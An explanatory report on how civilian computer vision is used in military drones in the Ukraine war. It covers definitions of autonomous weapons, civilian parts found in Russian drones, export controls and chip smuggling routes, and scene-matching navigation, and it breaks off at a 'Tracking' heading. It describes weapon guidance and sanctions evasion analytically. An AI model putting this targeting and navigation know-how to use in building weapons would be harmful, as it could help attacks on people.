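# Civilian Computer Vision in Military Drones and What Outsiders Can Know About Their Autonomy

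## What does it mean to call a drone autonomous?

A drone is an aircraft that flies without a crew on board. Large numbers of small, cheap drones are used at the front in the war in Ukraine, many of them built around cameras, small computers and image-recognition software that engineers first made for civilian robots. The two kinds that come up most often are FPV ("first-person view") drones and loitering munitions. A pilot steers an FPV drone by watching video from its camera, and usually flies it straight into the target. A loitering munition flies over an area until a target appears, then dives into it.

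Companies, ministries and reporters describe some of these drones as autonomous. The word can describe an aircraft that holds its course when the radio link fails, or one whose software picks out and attacks a vehicle that no person has seen. The term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, a central complaint of Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026.

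### The steps of an attack

An attack by drone breaks down into eight steps, and either a person or software can carry out each of them.

1. Navigate: the drone reaches the right area. A pilot can fly it there by video, or software can follow satellite signals or match camera images against stored pictures of the ground (visual navigation).
2. Search: the camera sweeps the ground where targets might be.
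3. Detect: an object stands out from the background. There is something by the treeline.
4. Identify: the something turns out to be a tank, or a truck, or a tractor.
5. Select: out of everything in view, this one object becomes the target.
6. Approve: somebody, or some rule in the software, permits force against it. For a lone pilot this happens in the same instant as selection.
7. Steer: the drone flies the last stretch. When software does this toward a target already chosen, engineers speak of terminal guidance, or "last-mile" guidance.
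8. Strike: the warhead goes off, because a pilot throws a switch or a fuse touches something.

Militaries have their own lists, such as the American "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess." Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, use this list to argue that autonomy is a property of functions, so a useful description of a weapon names the functions that software performs. Calling a drone "autonomous" doesn't show whether software only navigates while a pilot does everything else, or a pilot flies the drone to the front and software does the rest.

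Some steps also matter more than others. Lundgren and Wood worry much less about software that follows a target a person has already identified than about software that finds the target and leaves the following to a person, although neither automates the whole attack. The number of automated steps is therefore a poor measure. A drone that automates six of the eight steps may raise fewer concerns than one that automates three, if only the second automates target selection.

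None of this requires artificial intelligence. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the US Navy in 1980 and that searches for incoming missiles, evaluates them, tracks them and fires without operator input. Such systems have mostly operated where there are no civilians, against targets that were almost certainly military. Trained image software makes it possible to use weapons in the same way over roads and fields, where a truck may be military or civilian.

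### How software sees a target

Two kinds of program do most of the visual processing. One is a detector, which takes an image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a label (such as "truck") and a score, commonly between 0 and 1, for how well the contents of the box fit that label. It detects and identifies objects in one step.

Engineers train the detector on examples rather than writing rules for what a truck looks like. They collect a large number of images on which people have already drawn and labelled the boxes, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its boxes come close to the human ones. The detector can therefore apply only the labels in its training images, and it will apply them to whatever resembles those images, which may include a decoy or a farm vehicle. Somebody also has to choose the score above which a box counts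 as a find. Lowering this threshold makes the detector miss fewer real trucks but report more that are not there.

A tracker only follows a patch of the picture that a person or a detector has marked in one frame. It looks for the most similar patch in each new frame, many times a second. It needs no label for the object, so it will follow a tank or a haystack equally well. Other software uses the patch's position in the picture to work out which way to turn the aircraft, and that is enough for terminal guidance.

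Neither program selects a target by itself. A pilot can select one by tapping on a box, or a short piece of ordinary code can pick the box with the highest score. That code may be the only difference between a drone that proposes targets and one that attacks them.

All of it can run on an edge computer, a board small enough for a drone to carry, which runs trained models without a network connection. A detector on a distant server would depend on a radio link, which the enemy will try to jam.

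Engineers say that such software "perceives" and "decides", words that are easily misunderstood. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) explain in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that, in robotics, perception means matching patterns in sensor data with recorded data, and decision-making means choosing a course of action by criteria people set beforehand.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public argument uses other terms, which describe the approval step. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the attack goes ahead unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody is involved after launch.

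The phrases are less exact than they sound, because an approval can be a considered judgement or just a click. Sari notes that automation in targeting sometimes leaves the operator with nothing to do but confirm, and some diplomats worry that a weapon could fall outside the definition of an autonomous one merely because a person rubber-stamps the machine's proposals.

Being on the loop matters only if the supervisor has the time to step in and a mechanism for doing so, as Boulanin and colleagues explain. The crew of a ship's gun may have both. The supervisor of a small drone behind enemy lines can step in only while the radio link works. If jamming cuts the link, the supervisor is out of the loop, even though the drone's software hasn't changed.

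Official statements can also mislead because a system can be both autonomous and supervised by a human. The American definition explicitly includes operator-supervised weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a person watching who can intervene.

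### Two definitions and an unclear verb

The American definition comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive treats a weapon as autonomous if it, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

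*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) says that this is the definition authors cite most often, but that there is no agreed benchmark for classing a weapon as fully autonomous and most of the literature treats autonomy as a spectrum. The wording may also be replaced. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until early September, to update the directive, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It is unclear whether a new text has come out; Lundgren and Wood still quote the 2023 version in a draft dated 3 November.

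The ICRC likewise describes autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention, and it also explains how they do so. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors detect heat, shape, movement or some other signal. The weapon applies force when the signal matches a generalized "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore cannot know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous if its autonomy is limited to navigation or to "locking on" to a target that somebody has already defined.

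That is more precise, but both definitions still depend heavily on what "select" means. Suppose an operator sends a drone to attack tanks in a certain valley, and its software finds a tank and steers the drone into a dive. Sari gives two answers to who selected the target. If selecting includes choosing the category "tanks", the operator and the software did it together, and target selection is never fully automatic. If selecting means only finding this particular tank, the software did all of it, but only because the definition leaves out what the operator contributed.

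It is also unclear how many of the eight steps "select" covers. In ordinary speech, to select is to choose among alternatives, so one might say that a drone attacking the only tank in a valley identified and engaged a target but did not select one. A wider reading includes searching, detecting and identifying. According to Sari, the ICRC took the wider reading in 2015 but later proposed to diplomats that identification be a separate function. "Identify" is ambiguous too. Sari counts at least five senses of it in the United Nations talks, from mere detection by a sensor to the legal judgement that something is a military objective, which requires far more than a detector's label.

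Landmines show how far the readings can differ. A mine explodes when a vehicle sets it off, with no human intervention, and the ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. In Sari's view, a mine selects nothing because it only reacts and makes no comparative choice.

"Specific target groups" in the American text is also imprecise. An operator who has watched three tanks pull into a wood and sends a drone after those three has plausibly selected a specific group, while one who sends it after any tank in the wood that afternoon has selected a category. The wording does not settle the cases in between, such as when the tanks were there an hour ago, or when there were three or perhaps five.

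Sari suggests focusing less on the verbs and asking which selection tasks people complete before activation and which they leave to the system. For drones, we can ask more simply whether a person or the software chose the particular object that the drone hit. A self-targeting drone is one whose software makes that choice. Reports usually call it a fully autonomous drone, which overstates the software's role because people still choose the kind of target, the area and the moment of launch. Whether a person or the software chose the object also affects who can meet the attacker's legal duty to verify a target, and when.

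### Four drones, step by step

Four simple cases show where the lines fall. They are types, and real drones mix them.

| Step | Piloted by radio | Flown to fixed coordinates | Locked on by a pilot | Searching an area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Pilot | Software | Pilot | Software |
| Search | Pilot | People, before launch | Pilot | Software |
| Detect | Pilot | People, before launch | Pilot | Software |
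| Identify | Pilot | People, before launch | Pilot | Software, against a class that people set |
| Select | Pilot | People, before launch | Pilot | Software |
| Approve | Pilot | People, before launch | Pilot, at lock-on | People, before launch, for the class only |
| Steer | Pilot | Software | Software | Software |
| Strike | Pilot or fuse | Fuse or software | Fuse or software | Fuse or software |
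| Autonomous weapon? | No | No | No | Yes |

An ordinary FPV drone is piloted by radio. Software keeps even this drone level in the air, but a person handles everything involving the target. If the radio link drops in the last seconds of flight, the pilot loses control.

The drone flown to fixed coordinates attacks without human involvement after launch, but it is not an autonomous weapon on either definition. Sari writes that missiles that fly to preset coordinates have "no target selection capability at all". People found, judged and chose the target beforehand, and the drone flies to a point on the map. If the truck has since driven off, the drone hits the place where the truck was. "Out of the loop" and "autonomous weapon" therefore mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably.

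With lock-on, a pilot flies to the area, sees a vehicle, marks it on the screen and lets the tracker take over. Because a person has picked the object, the weapon falls into the American semi-autonomous category and outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. A steering error can still make the drone hit something that no person chose. Smoke or a second vehicle may cross the picture, and the tracker may then follow the wrong patch of the image.

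Only the drone that searches an area uses software to select its target. People give it a class of object, an area to search and perhaps a time limit. The software then looks for anything that fits and, in Sari's description, treats a match as approval. His example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that compares radar emissions with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without human confirmation. A camera and an object detector can replace the radar receiver. If a supervisor watches the video and can call off the attack, the human is "on the loop", but the drone is still an autonomous weapon.

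### What it could do, how it was set, what it did

The table describes four ways of attacking rather than four kinds of aircraft. One drone with a camera, an edge computer, a detector and a tracker might fly any of the four missions. People discussing autonomy regularly conflate three separate questions.

One is about capability, meaning what the hardware and software could do. The definitions tend to focus on this. The American text uses "can select", and the wording that a UN expert group agreed in September 2026 uses "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) raises the difficulty that the UN phrase, read literally, might be too broad, including a sensor elsewhere in a network merely because its data could be used in an attack. Defining autonomy by capability can also exclude too much. A weapon with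 a temporary fault cannot, strictly, select anything, so Lundgren and Wood would add "if properly functioning".

A drone's autonomy also depends on its settings: which mode the operators switched on, which classes of object they allowed, how large an area they set, and whether the software had to wait for a person's approval. The ICRC allows for this when it refers to weapons that work autonomously only in some modes. Settings can also change in flight. Lundgren and Wood imagine armed drones that find enemy positions on a reconnaissance mission, and human overseers who then switch them to "reconnaissance and strike".

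A setting can even move a weapon from one category to another. Some homing munitions lock on only after launch. The operator fires them when the seeker should find the one target the operator has in mind, so the operator can be said to have selected it. Sari points out that as the release settings are widened to let the seeker take any target of a given class within a search area, the same munition gradually becomes a weapon that selects its own targets, with no hardware change needed.

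The remaining question is about use, or what happened in a given attack. A crew may launch a drone with its search mode on, then take manual control because the pilot spots a better target. Or the software may find no target, and the drone may come down in a field.

The best-known disputed case depends on this distinction. A UN panel of experts described the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition reportedly used against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020, as having a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari replies that the panel's account, even taken at face value, does not establish that the munition carried out the full selection process on board. A drone would not need to do that to be self-targeting, because finding and picking one object from a class would be enough. But the panel's phrase describes a capability, so it does not show whether software or a person picked anything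 that a Kargu-2 hit in Libya.

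## Which civilian parts are found in military drones, and can they be kept out?

A drone's hardware limits what it could do and is the part that outsiders can examine most directly. The Defence Intelligence of Ukraine (DIU), the country's military intelligence agency, takes apart Russian weapons that have crashed or been shot down and records the results in a public database called War & Sanctions. The database held 6,377 component records on 13 November 2026, according to *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026), a lawyer's newsletter.

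Nine of those records name the American chip company Nvidia. Most are for boards or processors from Jetson, a line of edge computers that Nvidia sells for robots, factory automation and research. The nine records show which types of weapon have contained Nvidia parts but not how many individual weapons have, because one record may stand for a single recovered board or for a part in every drone of that type.

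### What the teardowns found

Much of the published detail concerns three Russian weapons. The Lancet-3 is a loitering munition made by Zala Aero. Faragasso studied it for the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. The resulting report, *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, identifies its components from online photographs of captured and dismantled Lancets. The V2U is a winged attack drone, 1.2 metres across, that Russian forces were flying near Sumy in 2025. The DIU published details of its components that June, and *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the agency on the drone's computer.

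The Geran-2 is Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136, a long-range drone that normally flies to fixed coordinates. Litnarovych's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* reports the DIU's analysis of one, marked MS001, that also had a camera and a computer to process the pictures. *Almost 40 parts of the leading Russian UAV "Supercam S350"* (2024) describes a similar analysis of a reconnaissance drone by Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, the NACP.

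| Weapon | Part | Civilian purpose | Who examined it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet-3 | Nvidia Jetson TX2 computer | Image recognition in robots and cameras | Ukrainian teardown, March 2023; Faragasso, later, from photographs |
| Lancet-3 | Xilinx Zynq chip | Signal and video processing in industrial equipment | Ukrainian press report, March 2023 |
| Lancet-3 | AXI 5330 electric motor | Model aircraft | Faragasso, from photographs |
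| Lancet-3 | U-blox satellite receiver | Positioning for vehicles and instruments | Ukrainian military, February 2023 |
| V2U | Leetop A203 computer with a Jetson Orin module | Robots and automation | DIU, June 2025 |
| V2U | Sony IMX477 image sensor | Hobby and industrial cameras | DIU, June 2025 |
| V2U | Intel AC-8265 card | Wi-Fi and Bluetooth in laptops | DIU, June 2025 |
| V2U | Dualsky motor, T-Motor speed controller | Model aircraft and hobby drones | DIU, June 2025 |
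| Geran-2 (MS001) | Nvidia Jetson computer | Image recognition in robots and cameras | DIU, June 2025 |
| Geran-2 (MS001) | Ezcap video encoder | Turning analogue camera pictures into digital video | DIU, June 2025 |
| Geran-2 (MS001) | Xilinx programmable chip | Signal processing | DIU, June 2025 |
| Supercam S350 | Engine, video link, optics, battery | Aerial photography and similar work | NACP, February 2024 |

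The Xilinx entry for the Lancet has weaker support than the others. It comes from a report on the Ukrainian site SunDries that Faragasso cites without discussing the chip. Engineers can reconfigure the circuits in both Xilinx parts after manufacture, which makes the parts useful for processing radio signals or video at high speed.

American chips do the V2U's computing, but most of the drone is Chinese. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* lists the motor, the speed controller and the main circuit board among the Chinese parts. The board's maker, Leetop, is a Chinese company that builds a usable computer around Nvidia's bare module. Even the drone's mobile-network modem, which carries Russian markings, has Chinese components, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. Accounts differ on small points such as the Leetop model, which is the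 A603 in Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* and the A203 in the DIU's own text.

The number of foreign parts in a drone doesn't show how much foreign artificial intelligence it contains. The DIU counted 97 foreign components in the camera-equipped Geran-2 and traced 65 of them to American companies, but most of the companies on the list make parts such as voltage regulators, amplifiers and transistors, which go into almost any electronic device. The nationality assigned to a company can also vary. The DIU listed the manufacturer TE Connectivity under Switzerland for the Geran-2 and under Ireland in its V2U analysis.

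Nearly all of this evidence comes from one side in the war. Identifications of parts are still fairly reliable, because the photographs are public and the manufacturer can check them. Nvidia has done so at least once. Jackson reports that the company confirmed to the New York Times that the boards photographed in wreckage of Molniya attack drones were Jetson Orins. Inferences about what a part did are much less reliable. Faragasso writes that the Lancet's Jetson enables it to seek and track objects autonomously, but photographs of a circuit board cannot show that. They can support Faragasso's weaker statement elsewhere that designers can program such a module to identify possible targets and relay them to an operator.

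### Ukrainian and Western drones

Ukrainian agencies publish what they find in Russian drones but not what goes into Ukraine's own, so much of what is known about Ukrainian hardware and software comes from the people who make and use it. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It reports that Ukrainian drones, like Russian ones, use civilian technology. Developers take publicly available vision models and software libraries and train small models on small sets of images, so that the models can run on a cheap chip. They sell the chip and software as a module, sometimes with a camera, that fits many airframes. Ukrainian forces also fly unmodified DJI Mavics, which are Chinese consumer drones.

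According to research by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, most of the algorithms that guide Ukrainian drones on their final approach derive from free models that anyone can download. Breaking Defense (2025) reports her as saying that developers then retrain those models on classified battle footage, often for one sector of the front and one type of drone. A free model may already recognize trucks in street photographs, and the added footage trains it to recognize them from above, in winter and under netting.

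The flight software can also be free. In Operation Spider's Web in June 2025, Ukraine's security service smuggled small drones deep into Russia and attacked bombers at several air bases. The drones flew with ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot program that hobbyists have developed for nearly twenty years, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*. ArduPilot keeps an aircraft stable and flies it along a list of map positions. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) reports that it kept the drones on course when their pilots temporarily lost the signal. The same article mentions reports that the Ukrainians trained image software on old Russian aircraft in museums to find a bomber's weak spots. Some commentators called the drones fully autonomous, but Lawfare found nothing to substantiate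 that claim.

Western manufacturers also use civilian hardware and software. The American company Skydio puts a Jetson Orin in its X10 drone and sells a version of that drone to armed forces. Skydio's drones exchange data with Delta, Ukraine's battlefield-information system. Auterion, which supplies flight computers and software for military drones, grew out of PX4, a free autopilot that began as a student project in Zurich. A Jetson in a military drone therefore doesn't indicate a Russian workaround or a poor country's improvisation.

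### Why designers choose civilian parts

An attack drone that succeeds destroys its computer, so each successful attack adds the price of a computer to its cost. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* puts the price of the V2U's Jetson at $249. That is the price of the cheapest kit in the Orin family, and larger versions cost several hundred dollars. A specialist military computer would cost more, partly because its makers design it to survive years of vibration, heat and storage, and a drone with an hour's battery life doesn't need most of that durability.

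Power consumption matters almost as much. Nvidia rates the smaller Orin boards at roughly 7 to 25 watts, and the H100, one of its data-centre processors, at up to 700. Militarnyi reports that the V2U has a 34 ampere-hour battery and can fly for up to an hour. If the battery runs at about 22 volts, a common figure for electric drones, it holds around 750 watt-hours. A board drawing 25 watts for an hour-long flight would use about 3 per cent of that, while an H100 at full power would use nearly all of it and leave very little for the propeller.

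Civilian parts also come with software that already works. Nvidia's small boards and its large processors share one programming platform, so an engineer can train a detector on an ordinary workstation and move it to a Jetson without rewriting it. Vincent (2025), in *AI-enabled Russian loitering munition built on NVIDIA, Sony & Intel components*, identifies the V2U's camera sensor as Sony's 12.3-megapixel IMX477, which is also used in a popular camera for the Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer. Nvidia supplies software for connecting that sensor to a Jetson, so the V2U's designers could probably have set up the camera by following instructions written for students.

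The last reason is that many people already know how to use these boards. Universities teach with them, start-ups build delivery robots on them, and hobbyists answer each other's questions about them in public forums. A drone company can hire a graduate who knows the tools, whereas it would have to train its engineers to use a purpose-built military processor. CSIS makes a similar point about open software, which lets Ukrainian teams draw on research from around the world and update their products quickly.

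These advantages are the same whichever side is buying. They also make supply hard to cut off, because parts that are small, cheap, documented and on sale everywhere suit smugglers as well as drone makers.

### How the boards reach Russia

Nvidia ended direct sales to Russia in March 2022. After the Geran-2 find, a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that Jetson Orins are "consumer-grade products" for students, developers and start-ups, and are neither available in Russia nor designed for military purposes. The spokesperson added that Nvidia would cut off any distributor it found breaking American export controls. In August 2026, asked about further finds, Nvidia said in a statement carried by OODA Loop that many resellers sell used Jetsons and that "we cannot track products after they are sold".

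This is plausible, but used boards are unlikely to be the whole explanation. That month, the DIU reported finding a Jetson Orin in the S-71M cruise missile. *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile* (Dovhaniuk) dates its manufacture to March 2025, while *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* (Leong, 2026) dates it to October 2025. On either date, it was made less than a year and a half before it was found in wreckage, which leaves little time for a previous owner.

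Customs records show larger supply channels. Reuters, using data from the research group C4ADS, traced about $17.6 million of Nvidia goods that companies in Hong Kong sent to Russia between August and December 2023. Jackson notes that the shipments included Jetson TX2 systems, the type found in the Lancet, but that the records do not show that every shipment was illegal. TechSpot's *Russia field-testing new AI drone powered by Nvidia's Jetson Orin supercomputer* reports that smugglers relabel the goods as consumer gadgets and send them in small parcels through shell companies in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore and Turkey.

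In December 2026, the Finnish broadcaster Yle published the broadest count so far. Using customs data, it found that Russian companies had bought more than €100 million of Nvidia products since the full-scale invasion began. *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* (Morales, 2026) gives the sum in dollars. More than 300 firms had supplied the products from the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia, China and elsewhere, and most had made only one delivery. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* reports that some goods passed through the European Union. A company in Vantaa, near Helsinki, supplied Nvidia chips at least once to an EU-sanctioned firm in St Petersburg, and prosecutors have charged the Vantaa company's chief executive with sanctions violations.

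A firm that trades once and disappears is hard to stop by blacklisting, because it has stopped trading by the time it is listed. Legitimate resale is also hard to control, because each reseller may know only its own customer. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* observes that governments built their export controls around large, traceable defence contracts rather than small consumer shipments.

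The totals cover Nvidia goods of every kind, including graphics cards and data-centre equipment, so they don't show how many were Jetsons. But drones would need only a small share. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, out of nearly two million it built that year. Ten thousand boards at $249 each would cost about $2.5 million, a little over 2 per cent of the trade that Yle found. Controls that stopped 90 per cent of that trade could still let through enough boards for a programme of this size.

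### What American rules cover

The best-known American chip controls are meant instead to limit the computing power that China can assemble in data centres to train and run large AI systems. The October 2023 version of the Commerce Department's rule mainly rates chips by "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The rule covers chips that score 4,800 or more, and a further test covers chips that score as low as 1,600 if they fit a lot of computing into a small area.

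Nvidia's H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 16,000. The company advertises the Jetson Orin NX, a mid-sized board in the family, at 100 trillion. Only about half of that would count under the rule, which excludes the speed gained by skipping zeros in the calculation, so the board scores around 50 × 8 = 400. That is a twelfth of the main threshold and a quarter of the lower one. Leong likewise notes that the data-centre rules do not usually bar such small boards.

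The government could lower the threshold, but a threshold of 400 would also cover many other processors. Apple advertised the chip in its 2023 iPhone 15 Pro at 35 trillion operations per second, a score of nearly 300 if the operations are 8-bit. A processor that can recognize a truck from a drone is about as powerful as a phone processor that can recognize a face, so no performance limit is likely to separate them.

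Smaller parts are also easier to smuggle. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed talk of smuggling by saying that the company's Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and nobody would be putting it in a backpack. The Senate Banking Committee published a letter that quotes him and counters with a March 2026 case in which American prosecutors charged three men with smuggling advanced AI chips into China. If people can smuggle large systems or their chips, they can much more easily smuggle boards the size of a credit card, which fit in a pocket.

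The law is much stricter for exports to Russia. The United States has effectively banned exports of advanced chips there since early 2022, and most of the Nvidia products in Yle's data were on American or European sanctions lists. So it is already illegal for anyone bound by those rules to supply a Jetson to a Russian drone factory. The gap in the controls comes one or two sales earlier, when a trading company in a third country orders a few hundred boards that usually need no licence and says they are for robots.

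### Software needs no smuggler

Software is harder to keep out than hardware, which has to be physically shipped across a border. American export rules generally do not apply to software published for anyone to download, and ArduPilot's licence allows its use for any purpose. People in Moscow can download a free object detector as easily as people in Kyiv.

Some researchers have objected to how their work is used. The best-known is Joseph Redmon, an American computer scientist who created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), an object detector that he and his colleagues introduced in 2015. YOLO processes the whole image in one pass, while many earlier methods examined thousands of separate regions, so it was fast enough for live video. Redmon raised concerns about military uses of detectors in a 2018 paper, which acknowledged funding from the US Office of Naval Research. In February 2020 he announced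 on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research because he could no longer ignore its military applications and the threat to privacy.

Redmon could withdraw only his future work, and his existing code stayed online. Two months later three other researchers published a fourth version of YOLO, and many more have followed. Objections have more effect when a project still needs the people who object. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied object detection to drone footage, and Google let its contract lapse. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors. Not all free-software developers feel as Redmon did. 404 Media reports that ArduPilot's original creators were in awe of the attack on the Russian bombers.

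Developers can keep back whatever they add to the published software. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies encrypt the programs on their drones, because an enemy can copy captured hardware within weeks but needs much longer to reproduce software it cannot read. The battle footage used to develop those programs is scarcer than any of the parts in the table.

### What controls could still achieve

The case for controls is that countries in the sanctions coalition have some leverage over the supply of parts. KSE (2023), a report from the Kyiv School of Economics, found that a high share of the components in Russian drones came from those countries. Faragasso regards the Nvidia module as a possible choke point for the same reason, and wants manufacturers to sell critical parts directly instead of through distributors, check end users more thoroughly, and stop exporting certain items to China.

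Controls also raise the price, because each intermediary adds a margin, presumably a larger one when they risk prison. It is unclear how much extra Russian buyers pay for a Jetson. Even at four times the list price, a board would cost about $1,000, which might matter for a cheap FPV drone but hardly for a cruise missile.

Delay is harder to show. The Orin boards went on sale after Nvidia had left Russia, and the V2U was reportedly flying with one by February 2025. The manufacturing dates on the missile's module suggest that supply takes months rather than years.

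Controls have the clearest results in tracing suppliers. Markings on a recovered board can lead to a distributor, then to a trading company and a bank account. Nearly 80 of the 300-odd firms in Yle's data later came under American or European sanctions, according to pressorg24's *российские компании приобрели компоненты Nvidia на сумму свыше €100 млн*, a Russian-language agency report. In August 2025 Ukraine sanctioned 55 companies connected with AI-equipped drones, ten of them Chinese, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine Imposed New Sanctions Package Against Russia’s Military-Industrial Complex* (2025). Russian manufacturers evidently dislike the attention, since in some of the photographs that Faragasso studied, someone had taped over the logo on the Lancet's Czech motor. The motor's maker said that it had stopped selling to Russia in 2022 and that a third party had probably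 supplied this one.

The main argument on the other side is that these parts can be replaced. The V2U's Wi-Fi card and relay have many equivalents, and Chinese firms such as Rockchip sell small processors that can run detectors, so Vincent's conclusion that the drone would not work without parts from countries opposed to the invasion is too strong. The Geran-2's designers used a Chinese chip for signal processing before they switched to a Xilinx one, and they could presumably switch back. Losing the Jetson would hurt more, because engineers would have to adapt their software to a weaker or less familiar board. But it can be done, since Ukrainian developers already make their models small enough for cheap chips.

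Ukraine also faces a Chinese ban on the sale of key drone and microelectronic components, which CSIS counts among the pressures that have shaped Ukrainian technology. Ukraine still built nearly two million drones in 2024. The comparison is imperfect, since Ukraine's allies supply it openly and Chinese parts can also reach it through third countries. But Ukraine's experience suggests that losing access to the largest supplier changes drone designs more than it reduces the number built.

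Tighter controls would burden people who have nothing to do with military drones. Checking the end user of a two-ton computer adds little to its price, but seriously checking every buyer of a $249 board could cost more than the board. Refusing to sell to China at all, as Faragasso proposes for certain parts, would cut off many robot makers and students and encourage Chinese companies to develop replacements that no Western government could control.

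In December 2026 President Zelenskyy appealed to Huang to keep Nvidia's chips out of Russian missiles and drones, arguing that a manufacturer able to control how its components are used is also responsible for that use (Алєксєєв, 2026, *Якщо можете, будь ласка, зупиніть це*, "If you can, please stop this"). It is unclear whether Nvidia has that control. It could in principle design future boards to contact a server before they start, and block those in the wrong country. But engineers buy edge computers because they work without a network, a smuggler could activate a board in Shenzhen before shipping it, and boards already sold would keep working.

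## How does a civilian vision system become a guidance system?

A civilian vision program usually produces something for a person to look at, such as a dot on a map or a box around a cyclist. On a guided drone, the same kind of output goes to the autopilot, which turns it into a change of course. Visual navigation provides the drone's position. A tracker locates an object in the image after a pilot has marked it, while a detector finds objects without a pilot marking them.

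### Visual navigation

The software works out the drone's position by matching the camera's view to stored pictures of the ground with known coordinates. This method doesn't rely on satellite signals, which an enemy could jam.

Cruise missiles have navigated this way since the 1980s. The American Tomahawk used a system called DSMAC (Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator). *Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching*, a 1994 paper by Irani and Christ, two engineers who worked on the system, explains the method. Before launch, planners took a reconnaissance photograph of a place on the route, blurred it, and turned each point black or white depending on whether it was darker or lighter than its surroundings. In flight, the missile's computer did the same to pictures from its own camera. It then laid the smaller camera picture over the stored one in every possible position and counted the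 points that matched. Two unrelated black-and-white patterns match at about half their points by chance, so the true position should stand out with a count well above half.

A wrong position sometimes scored highest, so the missile took several pictures in a row. An early version accepted a result only if at least two of three matches fitted the missile's known speed and direction.

The engineers deliberately discarded fine detail because it took computing power to process and seldom helped. Shadows move and trees lose their leaves, while the broad pattern of a town stays the same. Even the broad pattern was not always reliable. Irani and Christ show a leafy urban area whose map, made from summer photographs, was unlikely to match reliably in winter. Analysts had to predict, for each scene, when a map would stop working.

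The Molfar Intelligence Institute (2026), a Ukrainian research group, reports in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons") that the unit that compares the camera's view with stored pictures in Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kilograms, and that a computer the size of a credit card can now do the same job. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, cites a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence technology adviser, that the stored pictures are also easy to get. According to CSIS, Ukraine's long-range drones also compare their view with stored satellite and terrain data, usually along a route of more than 1,000 waypoints.

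Newer programs do the matching in two stages. A coarse search picks out the few pieces of the map that most resemble the camera's view. A finer program then pairs points in the two pictures, such as the corner of a roof, and the geometry of the pairs gives the camera's position. *Exploring the best way for UAV visual localization* (Ye, Teng and colleagues, 2025) tested many combinations of such programs on 18,000 photographs that consumer drones took from 30 to 300 metres above 15 Chinese cities. When the map came from an earlier drone survey of the same ground, the best combination put 74.1 per cent of positions within 5 metres of the true position. With satellite pictures, it put only 18.5 per cent within 5 metres and 58.5 per cent within 20 metres.

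Satellite pictures did worse because they were coarser and older, and because their height data had only one value for every 30 metres of ground, which is not enough to distinguish a roof from the street beside it. An attacker can rarely survey enemy territory by drone beforehand, so the satellite results are probably closer to what a long-range attack drone could achieve. However, a military may have better satellite pictures than the free ones used in this test.

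*SatFix* (2026) addressed a harder version of the problem, locating a drone on a satellite map from a single slanted photograph. Over 45,306 test pictures, its median error was 46 metres, and 17 per cent of its positions were within 10 metres. A drone in flight should do better, because it can check each position against the last one and against its motion sensors, as the Tomahawk did. Even an error of 20 or 30 metres hardly matters for staying on a route or reaching an oil refinery, but it is too large for hitting a particular truck, so for that the drone has to see the truck through its camera.

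### Tracking

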